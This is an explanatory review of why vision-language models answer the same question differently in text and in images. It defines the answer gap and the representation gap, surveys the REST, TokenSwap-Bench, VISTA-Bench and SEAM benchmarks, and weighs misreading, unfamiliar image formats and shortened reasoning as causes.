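# Why Vision-Language Models Answer the Same Question Differently in Text and in Images

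## How a model takes in text and images, and what "modality gap" means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many papers call it a "multimodal large language model". People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about scanned documents and draft descriptions of medical scans. A model can receive words as typed characters or as pixels in an image, and it sometimes answers the same question differently depending on the form.

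In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions, Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks the first 4 miles in one hour and the next 2 miles in another hour. How fast must she walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour? Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave this problem to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. When they typed the question, the model wrote out the steps: 12 miles at 4 miles per hour takes 3 hours, Marissa has used 2, so she has 1 hour for the last 6 miles and must walk at 6 miles per hour. When they supplied the same sentences as a picture, the model answered 12 and wrote nothing else. Over the whole test set, it scored 94 percent on typed questions and 31 percent on pictures of them. The two conditions, which present the same content in different forms, can be called "text mode" and "image mode."

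### From words and pixels to one sequence

A language model computes with numbers, so the typed question first has to become numbers. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses a table to look up each token's embedding vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Training adjusts these vectors, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors.

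An image has no tokens to look up, so the software cuts it into a grid of small square patches. The patches don't line up with the writing, so one may hold the upper half of a 4 and the next a stretch of blank margin. A vision encoder, usually a separate network trained on images before it was attached to a language model, turns the patches into vectors. A connector (also called an "adapter" or "projector") converts these into vectors of the length that the language model expects, which are called visual tokens. All three models that Nikankin, Arad and colleagues analyzed in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) have this design, and so do the six open models that Sun and colleagues tested.

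The visual tokens and word tokens now form a single sequence, which the language model passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions, and another step, which transforms each vector on its own. In the attention step, the layer computes a query *q_i* from the vector at position *i*, and a key *k_j* and a value *v_j* from the vector at each position *j* up to and including *i*. It gives position *j* a weight proportional to exp(*q_i* · *k_j* / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the key vectors, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector at *i*. This lets the 4 in "4 miles per hour" influence the end of the sequence, where the answer begins.

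After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Everything it has written is therefore input for the next token. In text mode, the model had already written "3 hours" when it computed the remaining speed, but in image mode it had no written intermediate result to use.

Researchers mostly compare text and image vectors using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they are 5 units apart.

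This design does not guarantee that a sentence and a picture of that sentence become similar vectors. The typed sentence is converted into vectors that the language model has used throughout its training, while another network produces the vectors for the picture.

Some developers therefore train one model on both kinds of input from the start. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts designs by how deeply the parts join. Late fusion attaches a ready-made encoder to a frozen language model, mid-fusion feeds separate encoders into a jointly trained core, and early fusion drops the separate encoders and maps words and patches into one space. The survey classes Qwen3-VL, the family that includes the model in the hiking example, as mid-fusion. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) instead uses "early" and "late" for timing: whether images enter at the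 first training step or after a phase of text alone. A model can be early in timing without being early fusion in design. According to Nikankin and colleagues, Gemma 3's language decoder learned from images from the outset, but the model still depends on a pre-trained image encoder.

The model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) is early in both senses, with a single layer that maps patches to vectors and no pre-trained encoder. Joint training can still treat text and images differently. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the standard objective as next-token prediction with the loss, the error that training reduces, computed only at text tokens. A model trained this way uses images to help predict words but never has to predict an image. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with jointly trained decoders still perform worse on images. It is less clear whether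 the difference is as large in models without any separate encoder, and Sun and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to early-fusion models.

### Two meanings of "modality gap"

A modality is a kind of input, such as text, image or sound. Sun and colleagues use "modality gap" to mean the loss in performance when text is presented as an image. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) uses the phrase in the same way and reports a loss of 1.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 11.7 for GPT-5.2. A plainer name is "answer gap", meaning any difference between a model's answers in text mode and in image mode.

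The other meaning comes from contrastive models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption vectors with high cosine similarity. Despite this training, the image vectors and text vectors form separate clusters, and this separation is also called the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. "Representation gap" is a clearer term, and it applies equally to the vectors inside models that, unlike CLIP, write answers. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) use "modality gap" for this separation and "cross-modal inconsistency" for differences in the answers, while Sun and colleagues use "modality gap" with a different meaning.

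A large representation gap can be harmless. CLIP can label a photograph by taking the dot product of its vector *x* with the text vector *t_k* for each possible label *k*, then picking the label with the highest score. If we add the same vector *c* to every image vector, the score for label *k* becomes *x* · *t_k* + *c* · *t_k*. When *c* is perpendicular to all the text vectors, the second term is zero, so the ranking stays the same however long *c* is. Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that under certain conditions contrastive training produces a gap of roughly this kind. Shrinking it left accuracy on clean inputs unchanged but made the models' outputs more stable when the researchers disturbed the vectors. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that closing the average distance can even do damage, because the shift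 may reorder the scores.

A small representation gap also doesn't guarantee equal answers, at least when the gap is measured as the distance between the average text vector and the average image vector. Swapping the image vectors of two questions leaves the average unchanged, but both answers may then be wrong.

*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) offers a more direct test for models that write answers, although it compares sound with images rather than text with images. Cho and Park trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal vectors whether its two answers to a question would differ. Removing the average offset between the two kinds of input hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, so the offset did not distinguish the questions with conflicting answers. The two gaps can still be related. Van Sprang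 and colleagues found that models with more similar vectors for matching text and images also tended to answer more consistently, but this is a measured correlation and does not follow from the definitions.

### Equal scores, different answers

The answer gap comes in two forms. The accuracy gap is average accuracy in text mode minus average accuracy in image mode. Inconsistency is the share of individual questions whose answer changes with the mode. An accuracy gap of 10 points means at least 10 percent of the answers changed, but with a gap of zero, any number could have changed, because gains and losses can cancel out.

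One of van Sprang and colleagues' tests shows that a model can score about the same on text and images while answering many individual questions differently. They wrote new systems of linear equations, using only digits and the letters A to E to make them easy to read, and presented each as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 48.0 percent in text and 48.7 percent in images, but gave the same answer in all three forms on only 24.7 percent of the questions. Since each system had one correct solution, the model must have solved at least 23 percent of the questions (48.0 minus 24.7) in text but got them wrong in one of the other forms. It had transcribed every question correctly, and the researchers had set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the output. For anyone relying on a single answer, the rate of consistent answers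 matters more than average accuracy.

### When two questions are the same question

Papers about text and images make four different comparisons, often under the same heading. Marissa's trail can illustrate them all.

Someone can photograph the whole problem or render it as an image, so that the model receives the same words as pixels. Sun and colleagues mostly used this "rendered text". It has the same content as the typed problem but adds a font, a resolution and a layout.

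Researchers can also keep the sentence and replace the word "trail" with a photograph of a trail. *TokenSwap* (2026) makes such substitutions and finds that accuracy falls by 13.5 percentage points with one image and about 20 with more. To test whether the longer input caused the drop, it restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score. Nikankin and colleagues similarly compare a list of objects with a picture of those objects. A photograph matches a word less closely than rendered text does, because the model has to recognize what is pictured, and the photograph also shows things the word leaves out, such as the weather. *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) reviews studies of both types together as evidence that models respond differently to text and to pictures. They do,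 but failing to name a landmark in a photograph may have little in common with failing to do arithmetic on printed words.

A third possibility is that the trail's length appears only on a map, not in the typed question. A wrong answer still shows that the model did not get the length from the map or did not use it properly, but it does not show a difference between modes, because there is no text version to compare with. *MoGround* (2026) looks for questions that depend on one source by having a model answer each candidate question from the image alone, the caption alone and both together, and it discards those whose answers do not show that dependence.

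Finally, the text and the image may conflict, as when the text gives a distance of 12 miles and a signpost in the picture reads 10. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) creates such conflicts by pairing an image with a caption for a different scene, instructing the model to report one of the two, and checking which one the answer follows. The result shows which source prevails, but not whether the model would have handled either one correctly by itself.

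Only rendering text as an image or replacing words with pictures comes close to asking the same question twice. Tests with missing or contradictory information can help explain why answers differ, but they do not measure the answer gap.

### Six candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed six main reasons for the gap:

- The model misreads the picture, and a wrong digit or word enters an otherwise sound calculation.
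- The picture has a format that was rare in training, such as an unusual font or a low resolution, and performance drops for that reason.
- The model reads the question correctly but writes out less reasoning before it answers.
- The vectors for an image do not match those for the equivalent words, so the language model processes them differently.
- Visual tokens come to resemble the matching words only in late layers, after the model has already passed on information from them.
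- Training contained too few images, or too few tasks that required the model to reason from them.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same wrong answer. An odd font can cause misreading, and unbalanced training could produce any of the other five. Sun and colleagues favor shortened reasoning, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms could contribute to their results and that their experiments do not cleanly separate the mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues closed about a third of the accuracy gap on their tasks by intervening on late visual processing, but could not account for the rest.

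*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) proposes a way to separate reading errors from other causes of the gap. The model transcribes the picture, then answers from its own transcript as typed text. Suppose it scores 90 percent on the original text, 88 percent on the transcript and 70 percent on the picture. Reading errors then account for 2 points of the 20-point loss, and other causes account for the remaining 18. This assumes that the model reads as accurately while solving a problem as it does when only transcribing. If it reads less accurately while solving, some of the 18 points also come from reading errors.

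## Tests that put the same question in text and in an image

Researchers ran early versions of these tests on GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed up a 2023 paper by four of the same researchers. The team drew 50 questions from each of several datasets, gave GPT-4V each question as text and as an image, and told it to answer without writing out any reasoning. The reading questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4V answered all of them correctly as text and 74 percent correctly as images. The study covered only one model and 50 questions per dataset, so it showed that the gap existed but not how common it was.

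### One question in three forms

The equations that Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved almost equally well in text and in images come from REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), a larger benchmark that van Sprang and colleagues published in December 2025. It has four parts: MMLU; ARC, a set of school science questions; GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic word problems generated from templates; and SOEBENCH, the new set of equations. The researchers tested 15 models, with GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the newest.

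Each model received four requests per question. In one, it only had to transcribe the image. In the other three, it had to reason step by step and give an answer, once from text alone, once from an image alone and once from a mixture of the two. In the mixed form of a word problem, the story appeared as an image and the final question as text. In the mixed form of an MMLU or ARC question, the question appeared as an image and the answer options as text.

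The main results include only questions for which the model's transcription reproduced every letter and digit in the image. The researchers also made reading easy by using black type on a white background at high resolution and excluding questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained code for mathematical typesetting. Filtering by transcription made little difference, changing no model's average consistency by more than 1.6 percentage points.

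Accuracy on the mixed form can depend on which part of the question is typed and which is pictured. When van Sprang and colleagues swapped the two parts for four of the models, accuracy changed by as much as 5.7 points. Some of the inconsistency that REST measures may therefore come from how a question is split.

### What the scores count

REST has three scores. Let *N* be the number of questions, and let *S*(*q*) be the number of forms, from 0 to 3, in which the model answers question *q* correctly.

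- Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) = (number of questions with the same answer in all three forms) / *N*
- Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) = (number of questions with *S*(*q*) = 1 or 2) / (number of questions with *S*(*q*) ≥ 1)
- Max Modal Coverage (MMC) = (number of questions with *S*(*q*) ≥ 1) / *N*

RER measures whether a model's answers agree across forms, regardless of whether they are right. Among questions that the model can solve in some form, CFR is the share that it fails in at least one other. MMC is the score that the model would get if someone always picked the best form for each question.

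Consistency between text and image answers differs from ordinary accuracy. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions, each given once as text and once as an image. It answers 80 correctly in each form, but only 70 correctly in both.

| | Image mode right | Image mode wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mode right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Text mode wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

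The accuracy gap is zero. But the model solved 90 questions in at least one mode and failed 20 of those in another, so CFR is 20/90, or 22 percent. MMC is 90 percent.

RER depends on the 10 questions that the model got wrong both times. If its two wrong answers differed on all 10, only the 70 questions it got right both times count as agreement, and RER is 70 percent. If its two wrong answers matched on all 10, RER rises to 80 percent, although the model answered no more questions correctly.

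Shared wrong answers have a visible effect in the real data. The share of questions that a model solves in all three forms equals MMC × (1 − CFR), and whatever RER adds to that must come from matching wrong answers. On GSM-Symbolic, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny has an MMC of 16.0 percent and a CFR of 98.7 percent, so it solved about 0.2 percent of the questions in all three forms. Its RER is 20.3 percent. InternVL3-2B solved about 18 percent in all three forms, yet its RER is slightly lower, at 19.0 percent. Anyone who ranked the two by RER would put the wrong one first. (If two responses without a readable answer count as agreeing, some of DeepSeek's 20 percent may be formatting failures.)

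Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4V study has a similar oddity. Its highest reported consistency, 92 percent, was on arithmetic word problems, where the model scored 40 percent in text and 36 percent in images. Under their definition, the model must have given the same wrong answer in both modes on at least 56 percent of the problems. That seems very high for open-ended arithmetic, so they may in practice have counted any two wrong answers as agreement.

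MMC also needs careful interpretation, especially on multiple-choice questions, where guessing can inflate it. A random guess among four options has a 25 percent chance of being right, but the chance of at least one correct guess in three attempts is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. For this reason, van Sprang and colleagues illustrate MMC with GSM-Symbolic, where guessing rarely works. Phi-4 solved 85.9 percent of those problems in at least one form but only 36.7 percent in all three. Users could not simply gain the 49.2-point difference in accuracy, because nobody knows in advance which form will work for which question.

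### How consistent the 15 models were

Average RER ranged from 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 90.3 percent, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, averaged 84.7 percent. Even GPT-5-mini had a CFR of 8.7 percent, meaning it failed in at least one form on about one in eleven of the questions it could solve.

The lowest results in that range are weak evidence about how models handle text and images. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored close to the guessing rate on MMLU, and when asked to transcribe the equations it copied the example from the instructions. Phi-4 scored 47.0 percent on MMLU in text, 44.2 in the mixed form and 31.4 in images, but it gave the same answer in all three on only 8.8 percent of the questions. That is about the agreement expected if its three answers to each question were unrelated and its wrong answers were spread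 evenly over the three wrong options. Agreement is normally well above that level, because a question that is easy in one form tends to be easy in another. Formatting is one possible reason for Phi-4's low agreement, since the researchers counted an answer as wrong when their software could not extract it, and such failures may have little to do with how hard a question is.

The average also gives each of the four parts equal weight, so the 150 equation puzzles count as much as the whole of MMLU. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has an average RER of 54.3 percent, but it scores 87.6 percent on ARC and 13.3 percent on the equations. A user who asks only science questions would find it much more consistent than its rank suggests.

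Increasing model size helped little beyond a certain point. InternVL3 improved from 78.4 percent at 14 billion parameters to 80.8 percent at 78 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 84.7 percent at 32 billion to 83.7 percent at 72 billion. The effect of extended reasoning remains unclear because the researchers ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and switched off the thinking modes of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini, though they still told all models to work step by step.

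REST+, a harder version, adds ten pictures of each question that differ in font, resolution or color. GPT-5-mini's consistency falls to 67.6 percent, and InternVL3-14B scores highest at 72.1 percent. Comparing these scores directly with the original test is unfair because REST+ contains only MMLU questions, on which GPT-5-mini originally scored 85.8 percent, and requires agreement among many more answers. If each of ten pictures had an independent 4 percent chance of changing the answer, all ten would match the text answer only 66 percent of the time. A low REST+ score is therefore compatible with quite a small effect per picture.

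### Equations that no model had seen

Most models did better with text than with images. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 percent on typed MMLU questions and 77.0 percent on images of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite dropped from 79.4 percent in text to 50.5 percent with images on GSM-Symbolic. InternVL3-14B, however, did slightly better with images on all three public datasets. Memorization could explain an advantage for text. MMLU has been online as text for years, so a model may have memorized the answers during training and recall them when given the familiar wording. An image of the question might not trigger the same recall.

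SOEBENCH removes that possibility because van Sprang and colleagues generated the puzzles themselves. Each puzzle has three to five letters, which stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. The solver gets as many equations as letters and must use them to work out a final expression. In a made-up example, the equations are 2A + B = 15, A + C = 8 and B + C = 11, and the solver must find 3B − A + 2C. The equations give A = 4, B = 7 and C = 4, so the answer is 25.

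The inconsistency remained, and memorization of the questions cannot explain it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles in at least one form, but failed about two thirds of those in at least one other form.

The preference for text, however, became much less consistent. Nine models did better in text mode, some by a lot. Gemma-3-4B, for example, scored 75.2 percent in text mode and 57.4 percent in image mode. Six models did better in image mode.

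| Model | Text mode (%) | Image mode (%) | Difference in puzzles, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 14.0 | 33.3 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42.7 | 49.3 | 10 |
| Phi-4 | 13.3 | 17.3 | 6 |
| Mistral-Small | 60.7 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | 48.7 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 1 |

The last three differences are too small to mean anything, but InternVL3-2B's is not. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude from SOEBENCH that models inherently perform better through text. A nine-to-six split is weak evidence for this, and Phi-4's reversal is notable because the model had lost 22 points with images on GSM-Symbolic. Memorization may have contributed to its text advantage there, or equations may suit images better than stories do. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because the new puzzles differ from the public datasets in both subject and novelty. The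 limit on answer length may also have affected the results. The researchers doubled it for SOEBENCH because models sometimes ran out of room, but a model that writes more in text mode would still reach the limit more often there.

### Replacing words with pictures

REST renders whole questions as images of text on a white background. TokenSwap-Bench, the benchmark in *TokenSwap*, instead replaces individual words with pictures. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Google DeepMind published it in July 2026. It contains 1,516 MMLU questions with 6,946 pictures, an average of about 4.6 per question.

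The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash pick out words and phrases that a picture could show, and used a Gemini image generator to draw them. They then applied three filters, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

- The model judged whether each picture could stand in for its word in that sentence without changing the meaning.
- The model had to answer the question correctly as text, and wrongly once the chosen words were deleted. This removes questions where the replaced words make no difference.
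- The model wrote a short caption for each picture, and had to answer correctly when the captions took the pictures' place.

The last filter is the most useful because it shows that the pictures contain enough information for at least one model to reach the right answer.

All 42 models did worse with pictures than with text, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The smallest loss was 4.2 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest was 47.4, for InternVL2-8B, which fell from 76.7 to 29.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent that guessing yields. The model with the smallest loss is not necessarily the best with pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.7 points but still had the highest score with pictures, 92.6 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash had 88.4. Weak models can also have small losses because their scores have little room to fall. LLaVA-OV-0.5B lost only 16 points because it started at 41 percent.

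Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. The reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger, so a comparison within one family is more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 21.1 points and its reasoning version lost 12.0. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 and its reasoning version lost 10.9. Telling the ordinary models to think step by step did not consistently narrow the gap. It widened the gap by about 3 points for the 4B model and narrowed it by about 3 points for the 8B model.

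Among open non-reasoning models with published estimates of training compute, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gap 2.8 points smaller, and compute accounted for only a quarter of the variation between models. At that rate, closing a 20-point gap would take about seven tenfold increases. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the data, but the trend suggests that scale alone would narrow the gap slowly.

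The filters also introduce a bias. A question could enter the benchmark only if Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved it as text, which excluded questions that such a model can solve as images but not as text. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the filter, the ranking of the nine retested models stayed the same, which suggests that the original filter did not favor Google's models. However, the gap grew for eight of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, whose gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of any one gap.

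The result extends beyond multiple choice. The researchers made picture versions of 73 questions from GSM8K, where a model has to produce the number itself. Accuracy fell from 100 percent in text to 95.9 percent in pictures for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 74.0 percent to 1.4 percent, or one correct answer out of 73, for LLaVA-OV-7B. Across nine models, the gaps between text and picture accuracy on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.98.

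### Is a picture of a card equivalent to the word "card"?

Strictly speaking, replacing a word with a picture changes the question, because a picture of a card has to show a particular card, with a suit and a number. One of the benchmark's questions replaces "cards", "aces" and "gas tank" with pictures. A picture of four aces is also a picture of cards, so the model has to work out from the rest of the sentence which word belongs there. Eleven of the 42 models answered this question correctly as text and wrongly with pictures.

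The researchers acknowledge that exact equivalence is impossible and aim for a weaker standard, semantic recoverability. This means that someone who looks at the picture should be able to get the word back. To check this, they showed two people 213 of the pictures and asked which of four concepts each one represented. One chose correctly 92.0 percent of the time and the other 89.2 percent. Errors clustered in subjects such as virology, chemistry and economics.

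If anything, these figures overstate how clear the pictures are, because the wrong options were easy to rule out (a picture for "doubly linked list" had "computers" among the alternatives). The researchers give the same reason for calling the figures conservative. Each question also contains several pictures, and if people recognize each one 90 percent of the time, independently, they would recognize all of them in only about six questions out of ten. The true share is probably higher, since errors cluster and the sentence around a picture helps. But the check tested people only on single pictures, so it is hard to know how much of a 5-point gap on whole questions comes from the model and how much from the drawings.

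The source of the pictures also affects scores. For 376 questions, the researchers compared generated pictures with photographs from a web collection, and scores were 4.6 points higher with the generated ones. The researchers attribute this difference to clutter in the photographs. It is about as large as the smallest gap in the benchmark.

A control experiment most clearly shows what TokenSwap-Bench measures. The researchers replaced each chosen word with an image of the printed word. If sending information through the vision encoder caused the problem, the printed words should have lowered performance as much as pictures did.

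| Model | Typed word (%) | Printed word as image (%) | Picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

For seven of the nine models tested, printed words lowered scores by 0.4 to 7 points, and most of the loss appeared only with pictures. For LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-1B, nearly all of the loss came with the printed words. So for most models the benchmark mainly measures how well they recognize what a picture shows and connect it to the sentence, and only to a small extent the effect of visual input itself. This fits with the earlier control using blank images, which had almost no effect.

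Van Sprang and colleagues found something similar with chess. They asked yes-or-no questions about positions, such as whether a white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move, and presented each position as text, as a computer-drawn diagram and as a photograph of a board. GPT-5-mini scored 96.4 percent with text, slightly lower with the diagram, at 94.0 percent, and only 61.5 percent with the photograph. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

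Printed questions may still cause problems. The control in *TokenSwap* prints only a few words inside a typed sentence, and a model may cope with that but struggle when the entire question is an image.

### Printed questions beside photographs

*VISTA-Bench* presents 1,500 questions from existing collections both as text and as images. Of these, 500 have no accompanying picture. The other 1,000 are about a photograph or diagram, which the model receives in both conditions, separately from the question. The researchers had a model check the image versions of the questions for errors and reviewed doubtful ones by hand.

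The test covered more than 30 models, and their losses varied widely. NEO-9B-SFT dropped by 31.0 points and MiMo-VL-7B-RL by 0.3, though the two are similar in size. The newest models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B, all from between late 2025 and early 2026. Qwen3.5-122B lost 4.1 points. The newest models in TokenSwap-Bench date from the same period, so none of these results covers a model released since the summer of 2026.

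The uneven losses mean that reading print does not inevitably create a gap. The losses also depend on the task. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on questions about what a photograph shows, 9.4 on questions that required reasoning and 15.7 on questions that required specialist knowledge. The researchers suggest that small reading errors grow over several steps of inference. That is plausible, but the scores alone do not show it, because a model that reads perfectly and then reasons less would produce the same pattern.

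Across 18 models, putting the question in an image lowered scores by an average of 15.2 points when the question stood alone and 10.5 when a photograph or diagram came with it. The researchers think the extra image helps a model narrow down the answer. The second loss may instead be smaller because scores had less room to fall. Many models answered fewer of the photograph questions correctly even when the questions were typed.

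### Why the tests disagree

Four of these tests included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and no single number describes its modality gap across them. Compared with text, its score with images was 14.8 points lower when pictures replaced words and 2.7 points lower on the printed questions of VISTA-Bench. It was 0.3 points higher on the MMLU questions in REST and 4.7 points higher in SEAM, a 2025 benchmark by Zhenwei Tang and colleagues.

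SEAM takes its questions from chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, which already have standard notations in both text and images. A chess position can be written as a line of symbols or drawn as a board. Both versions specify every detail of the position, unlike the word "card", which leaves open details that a picture of a card would show. SEAM's weakness is that two versions can contain the same information without being equally difficult. A person may see at a glance on a drawn board that a bishop attacks a pawn, but when reading the symbols has to reconstruct the board first.

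*TokenSwap* compares the two benchmarks using eight models tested on both. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with correlations of 0.81 for text accuracy and 0.91 for image accuracy. But the gap between a model's text and image accuracy on one benchmark had almost no correlation with its gap on the other (−0.028). The researchers conclude that the benchmarks capture different aspects of the problem. This is surely part of the explanation, because recognizing a picture of a gas tank has little in common with reading a chess diagram.

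The published scores suggest that SEAM's gaps, unlike TokenSwap-Bench's, also partly reflect how good a model is at the subject. Across the eight models, the correlation between text accuracy and gap in SEAM is about 0.96. GPT-4o had the highest text score, 63.5 percent, and the largest gap, 15.3 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest text score, 30.3 percent, and did better with images. Part of the correlation is built in, because the gap is text accuracy minus image accuracy, but it also makes sense that a model that cannot solve a problem in text has little accuracy to lose in images. In TokenSwap-Bench, the same models scored between 68 and 94 percent in text, so all of them had room for a large drop, and their gaps show hardly any relation to text accuracy.

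The comparison also covers only eight models, so an observed correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. The result gives no basis for predicting one benchmark's gap from the other's, but it cannot establish that the two gaps are unrelated.

### Rewording as a baseline

Language models can change their answers when only the wording of a typed question changes. Replacing "How fast must she walk the rest?" with "What speed does she need for the remaining distance?" might produce a different number. If rewording typed questions changed 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers, its inconsistency of about 9 percent in REST would be little evidence of a problem specific to images. If rewording changed 1 percent, most of the inconsistency would come from switching between text and images.

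The main results of REST, TokenSwap-Bench and VISTA-Bench do not include a comparison between two text versions of the same question. Even asking the identical typed question twice would help. Van Sprang and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but GPT-5-mini does not offer that setting. It might have given different answers to some of the questions even if both versions had been typed.

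This weakness affects inconsistency far more than it affects the accuracy gap. If neither mode is more prone to random changes, they tend to cancel out in the average, but each one still adds to the count of changed answers. Chance is not a plausible explanation for InternVL3-78B's fall from 94.3 to 68.5 percent on about 1,500 questions. When a model scores the same in both modes but changes many individual answers, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with the equations, the change of mode may have caused all of those changes or only some of them. Testing the model on reworded text questions would be the easiest way to find out.

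## Reading errors, image format and shortened reasoning

Misreading, an unfamiliar image format and shortened reasoning can each cause the same drop in a model's score. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by giving seven models the same questions in five ways and sorting thousands of wrong answers by type.

### Transcribing first and solving second

The models were GPT-5.2 and six open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Five of the seven benchmarks consist of typed questions, which the researchers rendered as black text on a white canvas: MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (short programming tasks in Python). The other two, QASPER and SQuAD, come with real documents. The five input modes were:

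- Text: the question and the instruction are both typed.
- Image: the question and the instruction both appear in the picture.
- Image with typed instruction: the question is in the picture, and the instruction is typed beside it.
- One-pass transcription: the model copies out the text in the picture and then solves the problem, all in one response.
- Two-pass transcription: the model only copies out the text. A new request then contains the transcript as typed text, without the picture, and the model solves that.

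The two-pass mode works like the test in *Seeing Isn't Enough*. If a model answers incorrectly from the image but correctly from its own transcript, it was able to read what it needed.

The one-pass mode was nearly useless as a diagnosis. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored exactly zero on ARC in this mode, although guessing among four options would have scored about 25 percent. Most likely the scoring software could find no answer in their responses, since wrong choices alone can't explain a score of zero.

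The other four modes gave these results on GSM8K:

| Model | Text (%) | Image (%) | Image, typed instruction (%) | Two-pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
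| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that failed on Marissa's hike, is the clearest case. It solved 93.56 percent of the problems in text, 30.71 percent in images and 94.77 percent from its own transcripts of the images. One wrong digit usually ruins an arithmetic problem, so the transcripts must have preserved nearly every detail needed to solve the problems. Inability to read the images therefore explains essentially none of the 63-point loss. The model could still read less accurately while solving than while transcribing, but the difference would have to be very large to explain the loss.

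In the second pass, InternVL3-8B scored 10 points higher on its own transcripts than on the original text, and Pixtral-12B scored 51 points higher. A transcript can't contain more information than the original, so something else about the second request seems to have helped, perhaps its wording. This doesn't weaken the conclusion about Qwen3-VL-8B's reading, since no wording would let a model solve a problem from a transcript with the wrong numbers.

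A low two-pass score, on the other hand, is weak evidence that a model cannot read the pictures. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5 percent of the problems directly from pictures, so it could read them, but it solved only 68.2 percent when it transcribed them first. On ARC, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91.0 percent from pictures and 71.5 percent from its own transcripts. Several models scored zero on HumanEval in the two-pass mode, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the transcripts lost the indentation that Python code depends on.

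The strangest result came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which solved 94.9 percent of the problems when the instruction was inside the picture and 4.5 percent when it was typed beside the picture. The model had to read the same word problem both times, so the 90-point drop has to come from how it responds to the instruction. It may stop showing its work or give its answer in the wrong format.

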